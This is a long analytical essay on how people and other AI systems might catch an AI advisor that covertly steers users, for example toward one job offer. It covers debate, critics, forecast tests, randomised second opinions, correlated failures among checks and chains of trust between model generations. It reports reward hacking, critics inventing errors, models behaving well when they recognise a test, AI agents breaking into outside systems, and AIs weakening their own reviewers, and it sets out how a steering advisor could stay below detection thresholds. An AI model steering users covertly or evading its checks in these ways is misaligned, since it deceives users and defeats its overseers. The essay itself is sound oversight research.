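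If that holds for stronger models, the steering that is hardest to see from outside is also the most likely to leave a readable trace. An advisor that steers by fixed habit can't decide to behave during a test or leave a suspicious user alone, unless it has learned those habits too, so staged cases and counting should eventually expose it. But as models improve, they can probably do by habit more of what weaker models have to reason out. Experienced chess players see at a glance a move that a beginner has to work out, and a much smarter advisor might judge in one automatic step which letter will send the engineer to C.

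## Using other AI systems to check the advisor

An engineer who can't judge a letter recommending firm C might still be able to judge an argument about that letter. Suppose a second AI system reads the letter and C's accounts, and is rewarded for finding flaws in the advice. It tells her that C will run out of cash within a year and cites the page of the accounts that shows this. She can check the claim by reading that page, which she would never have found herself among nine hundred.

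A critic of this kind could also help when the letter contains only true statements. The advisor steers by leaving out A's salary and B's more interesting work, and a critic that gains when C loses has a strong incentive to mention both. Leaving them out would then help the advisor much less, even if nobody learned that it was steering.

### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue opposite sides of a question for a fixed number of rounds. A weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's reward is the other side's loss. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, because the opponent could expose any lie.

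The theoretical case for debate comes from the study of how much work different problems take to solve. To check directly that White can force a win from a certain chess position, a judge would have to examine every reply by Black, every answer to each reply, and so on. But if two perfect players play the position out, the judge only has to watch one game, because Black will choose the replies most likely to refute the claim. A debate likewise follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. In the formal version, a judge with modest computing power who reads one expert's proof can settle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

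Perfect play is a strong assumption, since an honest debater might need far more computing power than anyone has. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2023 design, doubly-efficient debate, that addresses this. Its honest debater needs only modest computation, and a dishonest opponent gains no advantage from having vastly more.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

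Suppose the advisor forecasts that the engineer's team at C will survive, and defends this with a chain of a thousand small steps about customers, suppliers and contracts. The forecast is false, so at least one step is wrong, but finding that step may be much harder than writing the chain was. Even the advisor may not know where the mistake is. An honest opponent can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Because of this difficulty, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, a judge who accepts every chain without a visible flaw will accept this one, but would reject many correct arguments by rejecting all long chains.

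In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats with that claim until the debate reaches something the judge can check.

The estimator can defend its doubt about the conclusion without finding the false step. If it gives each of a thousand independent steps a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

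The guarantee assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probability estimates change slightly. If each step in the chain were 99.99% likely to be right instead of 99.9%, the whole chain's chance of being right would rise from 37% to 90%, and nobody can reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a claim about a supplier. Some true forecasts about firm C may have no stable argument, and then an honest advisor could lose the debate.

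### What weaker judges gain

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific questions that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Before the debate, 41.3% of judges picked the right answer, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a separate condition, a single consultant argued for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge questioned it. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

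Reading a debate probably did help judges, but they were still wrong 42% of the time afterward. Debate's advantage over the consultant is uncertain. The 507 participants were divided among five conditions, and with about 100 people in each, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

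The AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers added no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for why debate helps only some judges. In their experiments, one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five model pairings, making judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong solution.

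In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges mostly summarised what it said. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are a small sample, but the explanation matters for an advisor much smarter than its users. A critic as capable as the advisor would be better than the engineer at judging the advice, but as the gap in ability grew, she would become less able to check the critic's claims, and eventually unable to.

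A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed little, so the method takes few resources to use. However, neither side in these experiments had been trained to win debates.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems for the approval of a weaker, fixed judge. When the model trained alone, it learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. When it trained against a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held, compared with a peak of 72.6% when it trained alone. With training on the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

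The critic also learned to exploit the judge, and it quickly dominated the game until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default result of debate training unless someone restricts the players. The researchers instructed the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it when the solver lost, and it learned to find fault with nearly everything. With a weaker judge, it often invented errors. A critic like this would object to an honest letter about as readily as to a steered one, so its objections alone would be little evidence of steering. Letting the solver answer the critic in a final round made up for much of the judge's weakness.

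Some users may do better with advisors that cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisors work through their differences step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and lowered those of two stronger groups by 2.8% and 3.7%. A person with a much smarter advisor is in the position of the weakest judge. But agreement between two advisors protects her only if they aren't both steering her toward firm C.

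### As the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. The overseer judged a debate, looked for the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, searched code for a secretly planted fault, or tried to contain an AI in a role-played escape. The researchers measured general ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

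They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability. The results were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for planted faults and 9.4% for the escape. Debate's rate is the highest, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. If a judge were right 51.7% of the time about both honest and steering advisors, passing the check would lower the probability that an advisor was steering from 10% to only 9.4%.

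These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Each step is easier than checking a much stronger model directly, but every step has to work. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time.

A more hopeful result in the same data is that, on one set of questions designed to tempt people into common mistakes, stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge, while stronger judges were more accurate. If that held at higher levels of capability, better judges could make up for more capable debaters. It may not hold, since the models date from early 2025 or before, and on another set of questions the judges' accuracy hardly improved with their ability. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and note that advanced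 systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Experts with opposed interests

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the experts are biased and everyone knows it. In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), two experts who know the truth advise a decision maker in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone if they lean in the same direction, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions. In that case, letting them rebut each other can lead them to reveal the whole truth.

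The decision maker in this model knows each expert's bias, but in covert steering the engineer doesn't know about the advisor's preference. The engineer can sometimes guess it. Lehr and colleagues found that AI models favour products associated with themselves, so models from two rival developers should lean in opposite directions on whose software a hospital should buy. On many other questions, they may lean the same way. The 16 open models in Elbouanani and colleagues' audit tended to favour Western companies over those from the Global South, so asking a second one of them to check for that bias would add little.

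A tester can also compare rival experts on their forecasts. An ignorant expert can pass almost any test he takes alone, but Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a simple comparison can tell him from an informed one. The tester favours whichever expert gave the higher probability to what happened. Either the ignorant expert soon falls behind, or his forecasts become nearly as good as the informed expert's.

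The comparison also helps expose vague forecasts, which the calibration test can't do. In the earlier example, a steering advisor said 50% every day, although the true chance was always 80% or 20%. A truthful rival gives the true chance. On a typical day, the outcome is about 1.21 times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the advisor's, so after 24 days the whole record is about 100 times as likely under the rival's forecasts.

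Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's test, also from 2008, checks whether each expert's forecasts are accurate given the other experts' forecasts. On days when the rival forecasts 80%, the advisor forecasts 50%, but the opportunity succeeds 80% of the time, so the advisor fails the test. The checker doesn't need to know which days are good, because the rival's forecasts identify them.

Both tests give their strongest results when at least one expert knows the true chances and reports them. If none does, the better of two records may still be bad, and Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that comparative tests can also be manipulated. Two advisors with real knowledge may also share a hidden goal. If both want the user to act as often as possible, both can say 50% every day, and neither test will separate them. If they have different goals and blur their forecasts on different days, each one's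 forecasts can expose the other's blurring. The checker therefore most needs a rival that knows as much as the advisor but has different reasons for misusing that knowledge.

### When the advisor expects a second opinion

People often check advice by asking another AI system, and an advisor can plan for that. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that wants to move a person's estimate to a target. The advisor knows what her personal AI would say but not whether she will ask it.

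Suppose the engineer expects to earn £80,000 a year at firm C, and the advisor wants her to believe £90,000. Without a second opinion, she gives her own guess and the advisor's figure equal weight. With one, she gives the personal AI half of the weight and the other two a quarter each. The personal AI would say £80,000. By the formulas in the model, the advisor's best figures are:

| Chance that she asks | Advisor's figure | Her estimate if she doesn't ask | Her estimate if she asks |
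|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100,000 | £90,000 | – |
| 50% | £104,000 | £92,000 | £86,000 |
| 100% | £120,000 | – | £90,000 |

If she always asks her personal AI for a second opinion, the advisor exaggerates enough to cancel it out, and she ends up with exactly the estimate the advisor was aiming for. The advisor misses only when it is unsure whether she will ask. With these weights, it does worst when she asks about two times in three. Liu and Sinchaisri also show that the advisor does worse if it can only partly predict what the personal AI will say.

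The engineer in this model naively averages the figures without wondering why one is so high. A real person who heard £120,000 from one source and £80,000 from another might stop trusting the first. An advisor that cared about its reputation would exaggerate less, which the model represents with a penalty for moving away from a reference figure. The advisor's target can also be the truth, in which case it is correcting for a bad second opinion. A checker who saw the advisor push against other systems' answers couldn't tell from that alone whether it was misleading the engineer or correcting for a bad opinion.

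Still, the model suggests that the engineer should choose at random when to ask for a second opinion and which system to ask, without telling the advisor. A much smarter advisor could probably predict what every weaker system would say about firm C, but not the result of a coin flip made after it has written the letter.

### Checkers that follow bad advice

The advisor can influence an AI checker that reads its letter, just as it can influence the engineer. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks such as picking the best deal among online listings or choosing safe code to add to a program. Another model, GPT-5, sent them suggestions. The models succeeded about 71% of the time on their own, 91% with helpful suggestions, and about 31% when the researchers told GPT-5 to steer them toward bad choices.

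The models could tell that the advice was bad, but they often followed it anyway. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, they gave harmful suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. GPT-5 was older than the models it misled, so it didn't need to be smarter than they were. There were only 24 tasks, and GPT-5 knew the right answer to each, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the drop.

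Warning the models that the suggestions might be manipulative recovered 18 of the roughly 41 points lost, and a more elaborate procedure recovered 36. In that procedure, the model chose an action without seeing the advice and separately rated the suggested action without seeing the advisor's arguments. The procedure then combined the two results while keeping a running estimate of how far to trust the advisor. However, the models also ignored some good advice, and their success with a helpful advisor fell by 17 points.

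For the engineer's checker, this means making its own recommendation from the three job offers before it sees the letter. It also means a checker that can recognise bad advice when asked may still fail to act on that judgement. But a rating is useful only if the checker can tell which action is good, and when the options are nearly tied, it has nothing to notice.

### Training systems to expose manipulation

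A checker could also look for the manipulation itself. One proposal is to train an AI system to persuade people of both true and false claims, and have a second system study which methods it used when the claims were false. A third learns to flag those methods, and the first has to find new ones to get past it. This would expose the detector to each new set of methods before users encounter them. People would check a random sample of its flags, which they can do as long as they can recognise each method once it is pointed out.

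Flags like these can be useful evidence, though not proof. If steering advisors used a certain style of argument three times as often as honest ones, seeing it once would raise a 10% probability of steering to 25%. The third system would have to be much better than the classifier the DISARM researchers tried, which barely beat chance at labelling manipulative messages.

The proposal is also limited to methods that people can recognise. An advisor much smarter than its users might steer them in a way too complicated for them to see even with help, or in a way that works only on one person at one particular time. The proposal therefore looks more useful for the systems that come before superintelligence than for superintelligence itself. The research could also produce a catalogue of effective ways to deceive people, which would help fraudsters and perhaps other AI systems.

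Another objection is that some questions have no agreed answers. To learn which methods go with false conclusions, the detector needs examples of conclusions that people know to be false. There are no agreed examples for a question like whether the engineer owes it to her parents to stay near them. People also disagree about what counts as a good argument about duty, so there is no settled line between persuading her and manipulating her. A detector trained on factual questions might still catch flattery or false urgency in moral arguments, but it would miss any trick peculiar to them. An advisor that wanted her to work at a distant firm might find it easiest to influence her through her sense of obligation.

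### Who checks the checker

An AI checker as capable as the advisor could also covertly steer the people relying on it. They couldn't confirm its honesty by reading its verdicts, for the same reasons they can't confirm the advisor's honesty by reading its advice. Adding a third system to check the second helps only if the systems fail in different ways.

If one checker misses 20% of steering advisors and a second independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. But if the two have the same training, and 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot they share, no number of such checkers will bring the miss rate below 15%. Shared training is common, because developers build several models on the same base and use one model to train the next. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single model played both the solver and the critic.

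Carro and colleagues found some evidence that panels of AI judges correct errors better when they mix models from different companies. They used prompts to give some judges on seven-member panels a false belief about a debate's topic, then had each panel read the debate and discuss it. When all seven judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from three companies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve the single-model panels' accuracy. Going from three judges to seven made no clear difference. However, the researchers supplied the false beliefs themselves, so the result shows only that mixed panels correct errors better when their members start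 with different beliefs. Outside the experiment, models from different companies may start with the same beliefs, because they learn from much of the same text.

Checkers might also cooperate with the advisor. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal models, which were supposed to be isolated during a security test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Robinson and colleagues recount that one agent at first reasoned that it should not attack real infrastructure, but ran the unauthorised code after another agent posted a go-ahead on a message board the agents had improvised. These agents were working on the same kind of task, whereas a critic earns its reward by defeating the advisor. That reward gives the critic a good reason not to cooperate, provided it cares more about the reward than about any goal it shares with the advisor.

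The checker doesn't always have to be as capable as the advisor. An older, weaker model that people have studied for years, and that seems unable to plan covert steering, can check a quotation against C's accounts, rerun a case with the firms' names swapped, or add up the fees of two funds. Checking is also often easier than doing. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks and puzzles, every model was more accurate at judging a solution than at producing one. One arrangement might have the advisor debate a strong critic while the weak model verifies every fact they cite, so that neither could win with a false one.

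This works for the parts of the advice that depend only on checkable facts. If the advisor and the critic cite only true facts and still disagree about whether C's team will survive, a weak model can't judge who is right, and a model strong enough to judge could choose the answer it prefers.

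## Whether one advisor could pass every check

Each kind of check has gaps, but an advisor with a hidden goal needs a gap that all of them share. The argument that a much smarter advisor would find one goes like this:

1. Each check constrains only some features of the advice.
2. A capable enough advisor knows which features, or can infer them.
3. What no check constrains is still enough to affect what happens to people.
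4. Such an advisor can therefore satisfy every check and still steer.

The conclusion is only about ability. It doesn't say that any advisor will have a hidden goal.

Establishing the third premise takes more than finding a gap in each check. Counting recommendations misses steering toward a goal that nobody thought to count, and recording outcomes misses steering through choices that nobody can score. To pass both checks, an advisor has to pursue such a goal through such choices in the same letters.

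### Testing the premises

The first premise is almost certainly true of existing checks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a formal version of it, in which a verifier simple enough to always reach an answer has a limited vocabulary for describing behaviour and can't detect differences that fall outside that vocabulary.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a similar point statistically. Let P(θ) be the distribution of everything a set of tests could record from a system with aims θ. The tests verify θ only if no other aims θ′ give the same distribution. If a system can adjust its behaviour to signs of being tested, a perfect record fits a whole class of systems, some of which behave differently elsewhere. He built an example from a small Llama model, which complied perfectly when the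 context explicitly signalled a test and diverged when the context only implied one. (An auditor could take some comfort from this, since disguising the signal exposed the model.)

His result covers only checks on behaviour. A truthful reporter on the advisor's internals would be an exception to the first premise, because it would give the reason for a letter regardless of how the letter looked. Nobody yet knows how to train such a reporter and be sure it is truthful.

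The second premise is already partly true. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Most methods that auditors use are public, so a future advisor will have read about them.

But an advisor can know how a check works without knowing which letters it will cover. Suppose the checker waits until the advisor has written its letters, picks 2% of them at random, and examines those so closely that she would recognise any steering. An advisor that steers 34 letters then has about an even chance of being caught, and one that steers a hundred is caught 87% of the time. Its intelligence doesn't help it predict which letters she will pick. Random selection makes a good check much harder to evade, but it only helps if the checker can recognise steering,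 and a close reading of a true letter about three near-tied jobs may find nothing wrong.

The third premise depends heavily on what the checkers know. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 engineers seem to have three near-tied offers, including one from firm C, and other checks let the advisor steer only those 3,000. If the offers really are near-tied, an honest advisor sends about 1,000 of them to C, give or take 26 by chance. If the checkers count recommendations of C, the advisor can therefore add about 26 without standing out. Each of those engineers loses at most two points out of 81.

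| What the checkers don't know | Engineers steered to C | Total loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 26 | at most 52 |
| That the advisor favours C | 2,000 | at most 4,000 |
| That C is really worth only 50 | 1,026 | about 31,000 |
| Both | 3,000 | about 90,000 |

In the first row, the engineers' combined loss is less than the value of one job. In the third row, an honest advisor would have recommended C to nobody, but the checkers expect about 1,000 recommendations of C, so they see nothing odd. The third premise can therefore fail where people understand the options well and have guessed the goal, but it holds easily where they haven't. The table also leaves out what the advisor gains, and moving 26 engineers might be all the advisor wanted if it could choose which ones.

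### What combining checks buys

Suppose five checks each miss half of all steering advisors. If the misses are independent, about 3% (0.5⁵) of these advisors pass all five. If every miss has the same cause, such as the advisor recognising that it is being tested, 50% pass all five, and the last four checks catch no advisors that the first one missed.

Real checks presumably fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the share of steering advisors that a common cause lets through every check, and let the checks miss the rest independently at a rate *m*. If each check still misses half of all steering advisors, then

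q + (1 − q)m = 0.5

and all five miss q + (1 − q)m⁵. The last column below assumes that honest advisors always pass and that the probability of steering starts at 10%.

| Share passing through a common cause | Missed by five checks | Missed by ten checks | Probability of steering after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
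| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.3% |

As checks are added, even a modest common cause soon accounts for most misses. With a 20% share, doubling the number of checks barely changes the number missed, whereas adding one check that the common cause doesn't affect would halve it. More checks also mean more false alarms. If five checks each wrongly accuse 5% of honest advisors, independently of one another, 23% of honest advisors will fail at least one.

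Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, analyse the same problem for methods of making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but a tenth of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, and found that the commonly used methods that require few resources share nearly all of their weaknesses. Debate and interventions on a model's internals complement each other better because, by their analysis, collusion between systems defeats only the former and early deception defeats only the latter. They call this analysis exploratory, and it concerns training methods rather than audits, but it supports pairing a critic with a tool that reads internals.

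For checks on advice, these seem to me the most plausible common causes:

| Common cause | Checks it could defeat together | Checks that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor recognises tests | Staged cases, reruns with swapped names, most audits | Counts and outcomes from real use |
| Nobody knows the right answer | Users' judgement, staged cases, outcomes, AI critics | Counts for a suspected beneficiary |
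| Nobody has imagined the goal | Counts, detectors trained on planted goals | Outcomes, if they arrive in time |
| AI checkers share the advisor's blind spots | AI critics, automated auditors, activation oracles | Counts and outcomes that people tally |

No single cause defeats every check in the table, but an advisor could pass them all if it recognised tests, steered only between nearly tied options and had a goal nobody had imagined. A more capable advisor is more likely to recognise tests and probably more likely to meet the other two conditions, so checks that fail separately on today's models may fail together on a much smarter one.

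There is some evidence of this trend for the last cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds more agreement on wrong answers among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because two better models may both pick the wrong answer closest to the right one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that as AI checking becomes cheaper than human checking, firms will use more of it and feel safer, even if the checker tends to accept the plausible falsehoods that the advisor produces.

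### The auditors' advantages

An advisor must avoid detection every time it steers, because auditors need to catch it only once. If each steered letter had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the advisor away, the chance of detection would be 63% after 100,000 such letters, and detection would be almost certain after a million.

This requires somebody to recognise a slip as evidence of steering. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes a politician who watches one AI present evidence that another has lied. The politician might trust the accused AI less, or might dismiss the lie as the kind of mistake AIs sometimes make.

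Auditors can also question many copies of the advisor. Neel Nanda, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, suggests looking for inconsistencies between copies that can't coordinate. This should work well on invented stories, because the copies will tend to make up different details. It should work less well on an advisor that steers by choosing which true statements to make. Copies of one model also tend to reason alike, so they could settle on the same policy without communicating.

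Another advantage is that developers can retrain a model that fails. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy based on this. The developer audits a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If any method finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training, changes it and tries again. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release.

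However, repeated attempts select for models that pass. Suppose honest models always pass and steering models pass 5% of the time. If one training run in ten produces a steering model, the first model to pass has a 0.6% chance of steering. If nine runs in ten do, the developer will need about seven attempts to get a pass, and the model that passes has a 31% chance of steering. The checks are equally good in both cases. A developer who publishes only the final clean result leaves out the most worrying evidence, the six earlier failures.

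This calculation ignores the possibility that retraining also teaches a model to evade the checks. Anthropic thinks that a full set of excellent checks might still work after thousands of rounds of retraining, but that two or three checks could fail after a handful. To find out, it proposes that researchers who know every check try to build a misaligned model that passes all of them. This would test the pass-every-check argument fairly directly. If the researchers succeeded, the checks would clearly be inadequate. Failure would be weaker evidence that the checks work, because the researchers would have tried only some of the possible models and would be no smarter than the people who designed the checks.

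### When one generation vouches for the next

Auditors can start while the advisor is still weak enough for them to understand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how trust might then build from weaker systems to stronger ones. People first establish that Agent 0 has no hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1, which is slightly more capable. Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

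Several researchers put some hope in versions of this plan. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour to handle the alignment problem better. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if people get the early stages right, they can be pretty confident that a system isn't sabotaging them.

Common causes affect such a chain differently from a set of checks on one advisor. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, all ten are right 60% of the time. If a single cause makes them either all right or all wrong, with the same 95% chance for each step, all ten are right 95% of the time. A chain of similar systems is therefore more likely to be right at every step than a chain of unrelated ones. But if the first step is wrong, the later ones probably are too, and nobody further along is well placed to notice.

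Suppose Agent 3 steers and nobody catches it. It then helps judge Agent 4, and has a reason to approve a successor that shares its goal and find fault with one that doesn't. Each later approval makes the record look better without adding evidence. The chain could still recover if an honest Agent 6 searched Agent 3's old letters and found a bias toward something nobody had thought to count. That would require people to have kept the letters, and the steering agents not to have controlled who came after them.

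Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the chain can break even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make kinds of mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. In one example, Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 has no hidden objective. If the papers are treated as independent, the risk looks very low, but they might all depend on one assumption about how such agents behave. If Agent N+1 is the first that can influence its own training, all the papers that ruled this out fail together.

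Early results on AI systems that train or check each other are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly matched the released model's alignment score of 72% on the automated auditor Petri. A monitor flagged possible cheating in 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 runs, and no confirmed attempt became a reported method. These results are encouraging for failures that people can already describe and measure. Covert steering between near-tied options isn't one of them, and a high Petri score would be weak evidence against it.

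Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, based on everyday use, that a separate copy of an AI reviews fairly straightforward work reasonably well. But when an AI launches its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that make the review much less critical. The post tentatively attributes this to a learned habit of playing down problems, which doesn't require a hidden goal. People who build a chain of trust should probably write the reviewers' instructions themselves.

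### Three different claims

The pass-every-check argument is often taken to support three claims, which need very different evidence.

No check available now can prove that an advisor isn't steering, and most people who write about the problem seem to accept this. Nanda points out that researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model can't easily rule out having missed it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites proofs that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program-like system has a given alignment property, though it notes that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify. Most safety claims can't be proved either. Drug trials, for example, can't prove that a drug will never harm anyone, but doctors still learn a lot from them.

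Results from cryptography can make this claim sound stronger than it is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test will find. The proof covers deliberate hiding by a person, so it doesn't show that a goal that arises in training would be equally hard to find. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a related result, but says that ordinary training is unlikely to produce its construction. It describes a looser sense in which a trained model could much more plausibly be hard to read, and notes that auditors who can examine the whole training process may have enough information to overcome this.

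*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a hidden trigger enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out the rule by repeating the training. But if nobody suspects the advisor's goal, the defender won't have letters labelled "steered" to train on.

The second claim, that no check gives any evidence against steering, doesn't follow from the first and is generally false. Santos-Grueiro says that his result doesn't make behavioural tests uninformative. By the rule for how much evidence a pass gives, the claim holds only for a check that steering advisors pass at least as often as honest ones, such as a staged test that every steering advisor recognises.

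A check can also limit how much an advisor steers without showing whether it steers at all. An advisor that kept its hidden tilts within the square-root limit would pass every check, but it would have to give up most of its influence to do so.

The third claim, that steering would in fact go unnoticed, is a prediction about people as much as about advisors. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues for it without assuming that every check fails. In its main example, an AI wants a politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime human advisor is undermining them. The AI has been right so often that trusting it is sensible, and this claim looks like all its others. Staff and reports repeat the claim, but they rely on the same AI. Politicians who verify everything fall behind those who don't. According to the post, this kind of persuasion probably mostly involves emphasising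 some evidence and ignoring the rest, with little outright lying.

It seems plausible to me that one advisor could pass every check if the people it advises are busy and have no auditors to help them. It seems much less plausible if the advisor's developer runs good checks and acts on the results. Steering could go unnoticed because nobody ran a check that would have caught it, which would be a failure of institutions rather than a limit on what people can know. People could also detect steering without any proof if the advisor were careless or its goal were easy to guess.

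### How capable the advisor is

Much of the disagreement about whether one advisor could pass every check is about how capable that advisor would be. Anthropic expects about half a dozen largely independent checks to be enough for early systems that are roughly as capable as human experts. To pass them all, such a system would have to keep its intention out of its written reasoning, hide it from tools that read its internals, tell real opportunities to act on it from staged ones, and get past people's spot checks of its work. Anthropic also says it has seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is weaker support than it sounds, because nobody would know about the cases that testing missed.

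According to the same post, its assumptions will probably start to fail for systems substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety, since such systems might find ways around the checks that no human tester could find. Nanda also doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants a portfolio of checks whose errors are as uncorrelated as possible. For superintelligence, he sees three options: not building it, relying on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or deploying it without reliable safeguards and hoping it goes well.

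*Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* is even more pessimistic. It quotes Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, where he says that people must get alignment right on the first attempt at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure leaves nobody to try again. The post doubts that even several layers of defence would work on such an attempt. This matters a great deal if an advisor could use its influence to take control before anyone had seen the results, but less for job letters, where people can discover years of steering, replace the advisor and still recover most of what they lost.

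One commenter on Nanda's post says that research on AI control usually assumes that methods such as questioning a model about hidden goals don't work, and relies mostly on showing that the AI can't do certain things. For an advisor, the closest equivalent is a limit on how many cases it can influence, like the one Fudenberg and Liang propose, which doesn't depend on any check catching the advisor.
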